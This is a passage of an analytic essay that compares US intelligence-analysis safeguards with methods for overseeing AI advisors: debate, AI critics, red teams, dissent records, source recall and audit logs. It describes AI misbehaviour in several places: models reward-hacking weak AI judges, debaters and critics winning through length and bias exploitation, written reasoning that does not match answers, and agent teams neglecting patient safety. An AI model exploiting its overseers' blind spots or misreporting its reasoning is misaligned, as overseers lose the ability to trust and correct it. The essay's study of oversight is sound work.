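*ABACUS* (2026) gives the example of a mystery in which somebody poisons Murray with bleach, which both suspects could get. Gloria has a motive, because Murray leaked her choreography to a rival troupe. The only thing linking Chris, a coach, to poison is an old report that a player once swallowed cleaning fluid by accident. When asked directly, a Kimi model stretched that report into a motive and accused Chris. A program instead asked separately about each suspect's means, opportunity and motive and scored each answer from 0 to 1. Gloria's scores added up to 2.4 and Chris's to 1.6, with most of the gap coming from motive. The program named Gloria in all five runs, while direct prompting failed every time.

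These puzzles suit the technique unusually well. The story provides the suspects, and the instructions for the same benchmark in *AbductionBench* (2026) state that the culprit is the one who has the means, motive and opportunity. An overseer who wants to know why a safety score rose is not given a list of possible explanations, and cannot use a matrix to identify one that nobody entered.

A model might also settle on an answer first and then mark the cells to match, filling in the form without changing how it reasons. *AbductionBench* describes a case in which Gemini 3.8 Flash wrote chaotic, contradictory reasoning about a murder and still named the right culprit, and another in which a model reasoned helpfully but failed to make the final elimination. These are single examples, but they show that a model's answer can fail to follow from its written steps, as happened with many of the trained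 British analysts.

Higher accuracy on the mysteries is evidence that PRISM improved more than the presentation. For other tasks, an overseer can run the advisor on the same files with and without the technique. If the conclusions never differ, the technique is probably changing only the presentation. It also helps to follow *ABACUS* by having the model fill in each cell separately before anyone asks for a conclusion, then having an ordinary program add up the results. If the model's own conclusion differs from the total, the overseer can start by questioning that discrepancy.

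There is less evidence for other techniques that an advisor applies to its own analysis. A key assumptions check takes little effort and gives the overseer a list to examine, but the list doesn't show that the advisor took its assumptions seriously. Having a model play devil's advocate against its own answer is riskier because models easily abandon correct answers, so it is better to use a fresh copy of the model for this.

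### AI debate before a human judge

In 2018, Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed AI debate, in which two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a judge decides between them. The proposal assumes that a false claim is harder to defend than to refute. Both debaters argue assigned positions, so debate is a two-sided form of devil's advocacy.

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025), 68 people judged factual claims about COVID-19. Half held mainstream views about the disease and half were skeptical. In some sessions they questioned two AI debaters, and in others a single AI advisor that argued for an assigned answer, which was right half the time. Debate raised their accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while with the single advisor it fell from 61.4% to 60.0%. Their probabilities had a Brier score (lower is better) of 0.231 after debate and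 0.335 after the single advisor, which is worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by answering "50%" every time.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result from experiments with 507 people on little-known scientific topics. The researchers arranged for about half the judges to start with a false belief about the topic. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after debate but did not improve with a single advisor. The questions had two possible answers, so 57.6% is still not much better than guessing. Groups did better when the researchers combined members' separate verdicts by vote, rising from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it. Letting people discuss the debate among themselves brought no further improvement.

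Debate was less reliable when a weaker AI replaced the human judge. It raised GPT-5.2's judging accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, but lowered a small Gemma model's from 72.3% to 47.5%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy also fell, from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop could be due to chance. An organization that automates the judging therefore can't assume that results from human judges will carry over.

Comparing debate with a single advisor also makes debate look better than it would in most offices. In these experiments the advisor argued for the wrong answer half the time, but a real advisor is usually right, and the person being advised knows it. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) tested that more realistic situation in *Confirmation bias*. Their 192 participants each answered four difficult questions on law, medicine and the grammar of an invented language, after consulting a model that was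 right on three of the four. Participants were right 71% of the time, and would have scored 75% by copying the model's answers.

Half of the participants had first read the model's arguments for both answers. This made them less inclined to follow the model and more accurate when it was wrong, but it did not significantly improve their overall accuracy. Their probability estimates also scored worse than those of participants who had not read the arguments. Debate seems most useful when the overseer has a specific reason to doubt the advisor, and least useful as a routine check on answers that are nearly always right.

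A debater can also win by exploiting the judge's biases. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, had 369 people judge AI debates about detective stories. In most of the debates, one side used extra length, jargon, logical fallacies or heavy repetition of early information. These tactics shifted verdicts towards that side by 8.6 percentage points, whether or not it was accusing the real culprit. The researchers had kept only debates in which the tactic swayed at least one AI judge, so the average effect of such tactics is probably smaller. Only 30% of participants correctly identified which side was using such a tactic, and those who did were less likely to side with it.

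Participants were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the real culprit spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. Liu and colleagues attribute this gap to speaking order, but each story used only one order and there were only four stories, so two easy ones could have produced much of the gap. An overseer can easily remove this doubt by giving half the judges the debate in reverse order. Capping the length of each speech and asking judges which facts decided the matter would also make sense. People whose explanations focused on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the others who gave explanations, although better judges may pay more attention to such evidence.

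### AI critics

An AI critic points out flaws in a piece of work without having to defend another answer. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) reports on a trial at a large AI conference. People who commented on the AI-written reviews valued them for catching technical errors that human reviewers had missed, but also complained of nitpicking, excessive length and misreadings of the papers.

A critic can direct its readers' attention as well as inform them. In *Multimodal Judges Flag, Humans Decide* (2026), reviewers checked AI-made video advertisements for errors in how they showed the product. When reviewers could see an AI's findings, the majority marked the product as wrong in 58% of scenes. When the findings were hidden, reviewers marked an average of 26% of scenes in the same advertisements. The two measures are not quite the same, and the increase could be real errors that people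 had overlooked or false alarms that they accepted. To tell these apart, an overseer has to include some items already known to be sound.

A shared critique may also make reviewers' judgments more alike. *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) reports that four people who read the same AI critique of a paper rated it 5, 5, 5 and 6, while the original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. Four ratings prove little, but an organization that relies on disagreement as a warning should have its reviewers record a judgment before they see the critique.

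Developers can also use critics in training, where the effect may be larger. When an AI judge rewards another model's answers, the model learns to exploit the judge's blind spots, a problem called reward hacking. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini model on mathematics problems with a weaker model as judge. Without a critic, the judge's ratings kept rising while the answers got worse. When the same model also learned to criticize the answers before the judge ruled, the judge stayed reliable for much longer. Peak accuracy rose only from 72.6% to 74.7%, but it lasted through many more training steps. Training on the correct answers reached 77.3%. The longer-lasting accuracy matters for tasks with no answer key, because the developer cannot see when accuracy starts to fall.

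This worked only after the researchers limited the critic's length. In early trials without a limit, its critiques grew longer, and it won almost every time because the judge favored long arguments. Kenton and colleagues think a critic will probably learn to exploit the judge unless developers restrict it, although a 150-word limit also cuts off explanations that might have helped. The method may also work less well with stronger models. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites research in which debate did best of four oversight games, but all four became less successful as the overseen system grew stronger.

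### Red teams that attack the system

Red teaming is the technique that gains the most when moved from intelligence to AI, because overseers can check the results themselves. In intelligence, a red team that plays a foreign leader can offer only an opinion about what the leader would do. If a red team gets an AI system to leak a password, the overseer can repeat the attack instead of judging how persuasive the team is. Outside testers have already used red teaming to find weaknesses in companies' monitoring.

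A red team's failure to find flaws proves little. The system may be sound, or the team may have lacked time, skill or imagination. An overseer can estimate how much the team misses by planting flaws. If the team finds 12 of 20 planted flaws, it probably misses about 40% of flaws like those, and perhaps more of the kinds that nobody thought to plant. The team should also include people or models unlike the ones that built the system, since a copy of the advisor will tend to overlook whatever the advisor overlooked.

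## Rules on sources, dissent and accountability

Techniques for challenging an analysis do little good if analysts skip them or their superiors ignore the results, so intelligence agencies also have rules about what a report must disclose, how people can object to it and who is accountable for it. Most of the current American rules come from reforms that followed the attacks of September 11, 2001, and the Iraq estimate.

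### The 2004 law and the analytic standards

Congress passed the Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act in December 2004, five months after the Senate committee reported on Iraq and three months before the presidential commission did. In *Safeguarding Objectivity in Intelligence Analysis*, Zulauf (2021) highlights three of its sections on analysis. The director of national intelligence must ensure that agencies consider alternative analyses and that their reports are timely, objective, free of political considerations and drawn from all available sources. The director must also appoint someone to hear analysts' complaints about slanted or careless work, a job Zulauf held from 2018 to 2021.

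The director's office, ODNI, turned these duties into ICD 203 in 2007 and revised it in 2015. The directive has five standards. Analysis must be objective, independent of political considerations, timely, based on all available sources, and consistent with nine standards of tradecraft, which tell analysts to:

1. Describe the quality and credibility of sources, data and methods.
2. Express and explain uncertainty.
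3. Separate evidence from assumptions and judgments.
4. Analyze alternatives.
5. Be relevant to the reader and address implications.
6. Argue clearly and logically.
7. Explain whether a judgment has changed, and why.
8. Make accurate judgments.
9. Use visual information where it helps.

The first standard would have required analysts in 2002 to disclose how much the claim about mobile laboratories depended on Curveball. The third would have required them to mark "has chemical and biological weapons" as an inference. To guard against excessive caution, ODNI also instructed analysts in the eighth standard not to avoid difficult judgments just to reduce the risk of being wrong.

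In *Policy for promoting analytic rigor in intelligence*, Mandel, Hendriks and Irwin (2022) surveyed 108 intelligence professionals, who strongly endorsed all of these rules. But in *ODNI as an analytic ombudsman*, Marcoci, Vercammen and Burgman (2018) point out that whether the rules improve analysis depends on three assumptions: that different evaluators apply the standards consistently, that a report with a high score is well reasoned, and that good reasoning leads to accurate judgments.

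Marcoci and colleagues tested the first two assumptions by having people use the standards to grade written solutions to reasoning problems. Basic training made the graders agree more closely with one another and with the experts who had developed the problems. But the results varied considerably with the method used to combine the nine grades into one score. The problems also contained all the information needed to solve them, which real intelligence questions seldom do. The researchers left the third assumption, about accuracy, for a later study.

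Some critics object that the standards only restate what careful analysts already did. That may be true, but in 2002 the Army's experts on the aluminum tubes had not checked a rocket's specifications, even though doing so was already common sense. A more serious criticism is that much of the trouble came from policymakers and the way agencies are organized, which no standard for analysts can fix.

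### What an AI tool would have to do

In *Analytic Tradecraft Standards in an Age of AI*, McMahon (2024) worked out what a generative AI tool would need to do to meet two of the nine standards, those on separating evidence from judgment and analyzing alternatives. McMahon, a senior government analyst, chose these two because they are the easiest to test with a simple tool.

A surveillance team might report that a suspected spy drove through stop lights, went the wrong way down a one-way street and then pulled over. A tool that summarizes this as "evasive" driving replaces the evidence with an interpretation. By McMahon's criteria, the tool should list the three actions, quote the report exactly and cite it so that the analyst can check. It may add separately, with its own source, that such driving can be a way to shake off surveillance. If a later report shows that someone else was driving,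 the tool has to revise its conclusion. It also has to offer a plausible alternative explanation, such as a drunk driver, state the assumptions behind it and explain why it is less convincing.

Reports on AI systems would also benefit from separating observation from interpretation. An overseer can verify that "the agent deleted a log file after its second failed login", whereas "the agent tried to escape monitoring" is an interpretation.

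McMahon also wants the tool to show the rationale behind its answers. This is much harder than citing sources accurately, because a model's explanation can leave out whatever determined the answer. An analyst can check a quotation against the original document without relying on the model's explanation.

There are criteria for judging AI summaries, but so far few measurements of whether models meet them. In Air University's *Measuring LLM Compliance with Analytic Tradecraft Standards*, an Air Force intelligence office poses the research question of how to verify that a model's summaries are objective, politically independent and traceable to their sources when identical inputs can produce different outputs. It gives no method or results. Traceability looks like the easiest to measure, since a tester could run the same request 50 times and count how many claims cite a passage that supports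 them.

### Source tracing and recall

Analysts used a known fabricator's report in the Iraq estimate because the report carried no warning about him. The Defense Department's human intelligence service had issued a notice about this source, from the Iraqi National Congress, but did not reissue his report with the warning attached. An officer from the same service attended the meetings to prepare Secretary of State Colin Powell's speech on Iraq, and later said he had not known that some of the material under discussion came from this man.

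The warning and the report were in different places, so everyone involved could have acted in good faith. The presidential commission described a remedy, which was to link the original report, the fabrication notice and the recall electronically so that anyone who opened one would find the others.

Readers also need a useful description of the source to trace a claim. After the CIA sent a former ambassador, Joseph Wilson, to ask about an alleged uranium deal in Niger, its report described him only as a contact with excellent access and no established record, so readers could not tell that he was an American envoy. The problem is worse when allied services exchange conclusions without naming their sources, since each may take another's report as confirmation of its own.

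Better information about a source does not guarantee that analysts will use it. CIA collectors passed on some signs that Curveball might be unreliable, but the analysts kept believing him. The evidence for early checking is stronger in AI systems. In the experiment with planted financial errors, a simple program caught most of the errors at the first handoff between agents but few at the last.

AI advice complicates recall because models build on their own earlier summaries. Suppose an advisor summarizes a safety test, then uses that summary to write a risk review. The developer later withdraws the test because the equipment was faulty. A search for documents that cite the test will find the summary but miss the review, which cites only the summary. A recall therefore has to search for documents that cite the summary too, then for any that cite those documents, and so on until it finds no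 more.

The AI has one advantage over a human analyst, who cannot forget a report. An overseer can delete the withdrawn test and everything built on it, then run the AI's analysis again. This removes the test's influence only if the model did not see the test in training and has not stored it in memory.

Federal News Network reports that ODNI issued a standard in December 2024 for citing open sources, commercial sources and AI-generated reporting. According to a summary by Pangea Research, analysts must give enough detail about an AI tool for readers to judge what it contributed. A different model version, prompt or setting can change the tool's answer. When a company resells somebody else's data, the citation should identify the original owner and any changes to the data.

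Analysts must also keep, for at least a year, a record of any fast-changing source that shaped their conclusions. A year may be too short for AI advice. The CIA took more than four years to withdraw the first reports from Curveball. The standard would not apply to him because he was a secret source, but a flaw in a safety test could take just as long to come to light. By then the developer may have retired the model that wrote the analysis, in which case a saved prompt would no longer reproduce it.

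### Recorded dissent

The October 2002 estimate included dissents from three agencies. The State Department's intelligence bureau did not see a compelling case that Iraq was pursuing a comprehensive nuclear weapons program, and thought the aluminum tubes were most likely for artillery rockets. The Energy Department accepted that Iraq was rebuilding the program but doubted that the tubes were part of it. Air Force intelligence disagreed that Iraq was developing small unmanned aircraft mainly to deliver chemical or biological agents. All three were at least somewhat closer to the truth than the majority.

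Readers of the intelligence estimate on Iraq could easily overlook the dissents in it. The State Department called the claims that Iraq was seeking uranium in Africa "highly dubious", but this comment appeared in an annex about 60 pages after the claims. The public version of the estimate did not name the agencies that disagreed, and it left out the Air Force's objection.

Counting how many agencies held each view would also have misled readers. The Energy Department had the government's leading centrifuge specialists, so its view of the tubes deserved more weight than one vote among about 15. Under ICD 203, agencies must now tell readers about significant differences of judgment. The rule cannot expose an error that every agency shares, and no agency dissented from the claim that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons.

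Software that combines several models' answers may pass on only the winning answer, so dissent can disappear without anyone deciding to suppress it. If seven models call a system safe and two disagree because they opened a log that the others ignored, the overseer needs to know about the log, which a tally of 7 to 2 would not reveal. A useful record would include the minority's reasons and evidence. It should also be made before the models see one another's answers, since agents sometimes abandon a correct answer when outnumbered.

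Simply instructing a model to end every report with a dissenting paragraph would only recreate the appointed devil's advocate.

### Ombudsmen and outside review

An ombudsman is an official who hears complaints in confidence and can investigate them. The office exists because analysts who object to slanted work may lose good assignments, travel or favorable reviews.

Zulauf describes a case from 2020, when analysts complained that officials were misrepresenting intelligence on Russian and Chinese threats to the American election. The analysts had gone to their managers first, but almost all the analysts told Zulauf that this had achieved nothing. Ombudsmen from three agencies then took the matter to him. He and his deputy compared officials' public statements with the written analysis and interviewed people at every level.

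They concluded that officials had politicized intelligence, and told John Ratcliffe, then the director of national intelligence, that he and other leaders had violated the law. Zulauf had a signed resignation letter in his pocket in case Ratcliffe tried to fire him. Instead, Ratcliffe, who now heads the CIA, made sure the report went out unchanged.

This is Zulauf's own account, but it is good evidence that an ombudsman can get a complaint past managers who ignore it. It also shows two weaknesses of relying on an ombudsman. Zulauf's report is dated January 6, 2021, two months after the election, so it could not correct what officials had said before the vote. The outcome also depended on his willingness to lose his job and on Ratcliffe's restraint.

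ODNI has since made the ombudsman a separate post whose holder can have no other role in the organization. But the ombudsman still reports to one of the director's deputies and may have to accuse the director. Congress provided a partial check in the U.S. Code's *Collection, Analysis, and Sharing of Intelligence*, which requires the director to send congressional committees a yearly account of the complaints.

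The people around an AI model need this protection, though the model does not. OpenAI overruled expert testers who had doubts about its sycophantic GPT-4o update before releasing it. An ombudsman with the power to delay the release could have taken up those doubts. Agencies and companies can adopt that arrangement without changes.

Outside review also applies to AI advisors for the same reason, because the reviewers do not answer to whoever wrote the analysis. Its value depends on their access to the underlying records. METR's reviews of Anthropic went further once METR could examine more than the company's own report.

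### A named owner

McMahon worries that AI will make it unclear whose analysis a report contains. An analyst who asks a model for a first draft may later struggle to tell which judgments were their own. He proposes a passage in ICD 203 requiring analysts who use generative AI to rely on their own judgment and to be able to explain their reasoning, evidence and confidence. He also recommends a permanent working group on AI and analytic standards, and an exercise in which one committee imagines how agencies might use AI in a crisis and another works out how that use could lead to an intelligence failure.

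ICD 203 still does not mention AI. ODNI reapproved it in June 2023, according to *IC Analytic Standards*, and the amendments since 2015 concern the ombudsman and annual training. FAS's list of directives showed no replacement as of July 2026.

ODNI addressed much of McMahon's concern in a separate directive, *Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Under it, staff remain accountable for analysis and decisions that draw on AI, and they must be able to challenge or reject its findings. Agencies must audit their AI regularly, keep its inputs and outputs traceable as far as is practical, and tell recipients when AI produced or substantially influenced what they receive. They can omit that notice for operational or security reasons. Nearly all of these rules exempt free public AI tools that an agency has not modified, so the directive might not require an analyst who consulted an ordinary chatbot to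 tell readers.

Accountability means little if reviewers don't have time to check what they approve. Someone who has to approve 40 AI-written reports in an eight-hour day has 12 minutes for each, so they will be blamed for errors they had hardly any chance of finding.

Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, tested what happens to responsibility when AI agents divide a job. Each team had a manager and eight programmers, all running on the same Claude model. It had to write software that decided which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000 per patient. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500. Of the 100 patients in the test, 28 had sepsis, so the software would have to treat at least 27 patients:

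(27 × $4,000 + 73 × $500) / 100 = $1,445 per patient

The agents could not meet both goals, so the experiment showed which one they would sacrifice. With the strongest model, Mythos Preview, the share of cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for teams than for a single agent. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 or less for the remaining two. More capable models did not consistently have larger gaps. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five, at 3 points.

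Having agents review one another's work did not reliably close the gap, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems. On the sepsis task, telling every programmer that it was personally responsible for safety did not help enough, and neither did requiring programmers to report concerns to the manager. A group chat partly improved results for some models.

In the best remedy, the manager wrote a safety specification for everyone, and one programmer became the safety lead, with authority to change any file. Across the five models, this raised the share of sepsis cases caught by an estimated 32 percentage points over an ordinary team. A lead alone added 26 points, though unevenly across models, and the specification alone added 15.

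Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem for someone else. Agents in teams tested the finished software less often, so they discovered less often that it was missing patients. When they did discover the fault, they were less likely to fix it. These three behaviors statistically accounted for 84% of the gap on the sepsis task, but explained the gap on the news task much less clearly. The AI that labeled the behaviors also had access to the outcome of each run, which risks hindsight bias, although it had to quote evidence from the transcripts.

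The researchers measured the benefit of naming a lead from the finished software, so it does not depend on those labels. They tested only Claude models, and their safety score rewards caution without counting the extra cost. Still, one agent with a duty and the power to act on it did better than eight who were all told to care, which supports the old organizational advice to put one person in charge.

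### Audit trails and box-ticking

Practitioners who are building an intelligence service around AI make the optimistic case in The Cipher Brief's *After the Intelligence Cycle*. They argue that a finished report leaves out most of the work behind it, such as the alternatives an analyst considered and the weight each source received. If AI handled the volume, analysts could record every such judgment as they made it. Nobody would revise the entries afterwards, and the organization could score them against what happened, using measures such as the Brier score. When a forecast failed, a reviewer could trace the error to one source rating or one assumption.

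For Iraq, such a log would have shown how many conclusions depended on a single decision to believe Curveball. The practitioners acknowledge that their approach does not have a long record yet, and that a model's account of its own reasoning is not a faithful record of why it reached a conclusion, so their system logs the judgments of human analysts. A log can still show which files an AI advisor opened, what it searched for and what it wrote at each stage. No inquiry has had that much information about an analyst's thinking, but the log would not show why the advisor made a judgment.

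Somebody also has to read the log. Anthropic had complete transcripts of its models' tests, but its first search missed a set that contained an incident.

A separate commentary in The Cipher Brief raises the opposite concern, that tradecraft will become a "performative, backward-looking bureaucratic exercise". Its proposed update would nevertheless add to the bureaucracy by requiring analysts to record more, including the data an AI used, the prompts and the reasons for choosing a particular model, though each requirement is sensible on its own.

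Marchio's *Tackling Today's Intelligence Challenges* describes how the CIA's director, William Colby, tried in 1974 to measure how well the agencies answered 72 key questions. Officers had to record what was known about each question, what was missing and how the agencies planned to find it, and later report what they had learned. Colby wanted to replace what he called an "enormous paper exercise", yet within months his own officers were complaining about the forms. One CIA official suggested tracking what the evaluation itself cost. Military collectors feared that the results would be used to justify cutting their budgets. Marchio, who later helped write the current standards, argues that many of that decade's reforms disappeared and that the agencies had to rediscover them after 2001.

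AI makes empty compliance easier, because a model can add a list of assumptions, two alternatives and a confidence statement to every report in seconds, whether or not any of them affected the conclusion. An organization can check for this by comparing each report's rating with whether the report proved right. If 78 of 100 highly rated reports prove right, and so do 77 of 100 poorly rated ones, the ratings reflect presentation. Marcoci and colleagues left this test of accuracy open, and collecting enough reports for it would take far less time with an AI advisor.

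The June 2026 essay on generative AI in the CIA's journal makes five recommendations, which differ in how much evidence supports them:

- **Label AI's contributions and record the prompts.** ODNI's rules already cover part of this, and it helps reviewers reconstruct an error.
- **Require dissent, devil's advocacy and structured techniques.** The experiments on analysts give little reason to expect more accurate judgments from the techniques alone.
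- **Use several models together with human judgment.** This helps less than it seems to, because models share so many errors.
- **Train analysts in AI's limits.** Training is sensible, but people with a little knowledge of AI relied on it too much in one large experiment.
- **Keep audit logs and review failures.** Reviews should include successes as well, or they will repeat the post-mortems' mistake of studying only what went wrong.

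The table below sorts these rules and the earlier techniques by how well they suit AI advice. The verdicts on recall and ombudsmen are based mainly on how those safeguards work, because they have been tested little directly with AI.

| Safeguard | Verdict | Reason or necessary change |
|---|---|---|
| Tracing claims to their original source | Carries over unchanged | Repetition can pass for confirmation in AI advice too |
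| Ombudsman for staff | Carries over unchanged | People who question an AI's work may also fear for their jobs |
| Outside review | Carries over unchanged | Reviewers still need the underlying records |
| Red team that attacks the system | Carries over unchanged | Overseers can repeat a successful attack themselves |
| Recall of discredited reports | Needs changes | Extend it to summaries, stored memory and later reports |
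| Recorded dissent | Needs changes | Save each model's answer and reasons before the models confer |
| Named responsibility | Needs changes | Name a lead agent as well as a person, and give both real authority |
| Scored track record | Needs changes | Use events later than the training data, and check self-assessments separately |
| Stated probability and confidence | Needs changes | Put numbers beside the words and test what readers understood |
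| Key assumptions check | Needs changes | Alter each assumption and see whether the answer changes |
| Matrix of competing hypotheses | Needs changes | Have the model fill in cells separately and a program add them up |
| Devil's advocate or debate | Needs changes | Use fresh copies, argue both sides and limit the length |
| Job protection for the advisor | Fails | A model has no career to protect |
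| Mutual critique within an AI team | Fails | It did not reliably make teams as safe as a single agent |
| The advisor's own account of its reasoning | Fails as a record | It can omit the factor that decided the answer |
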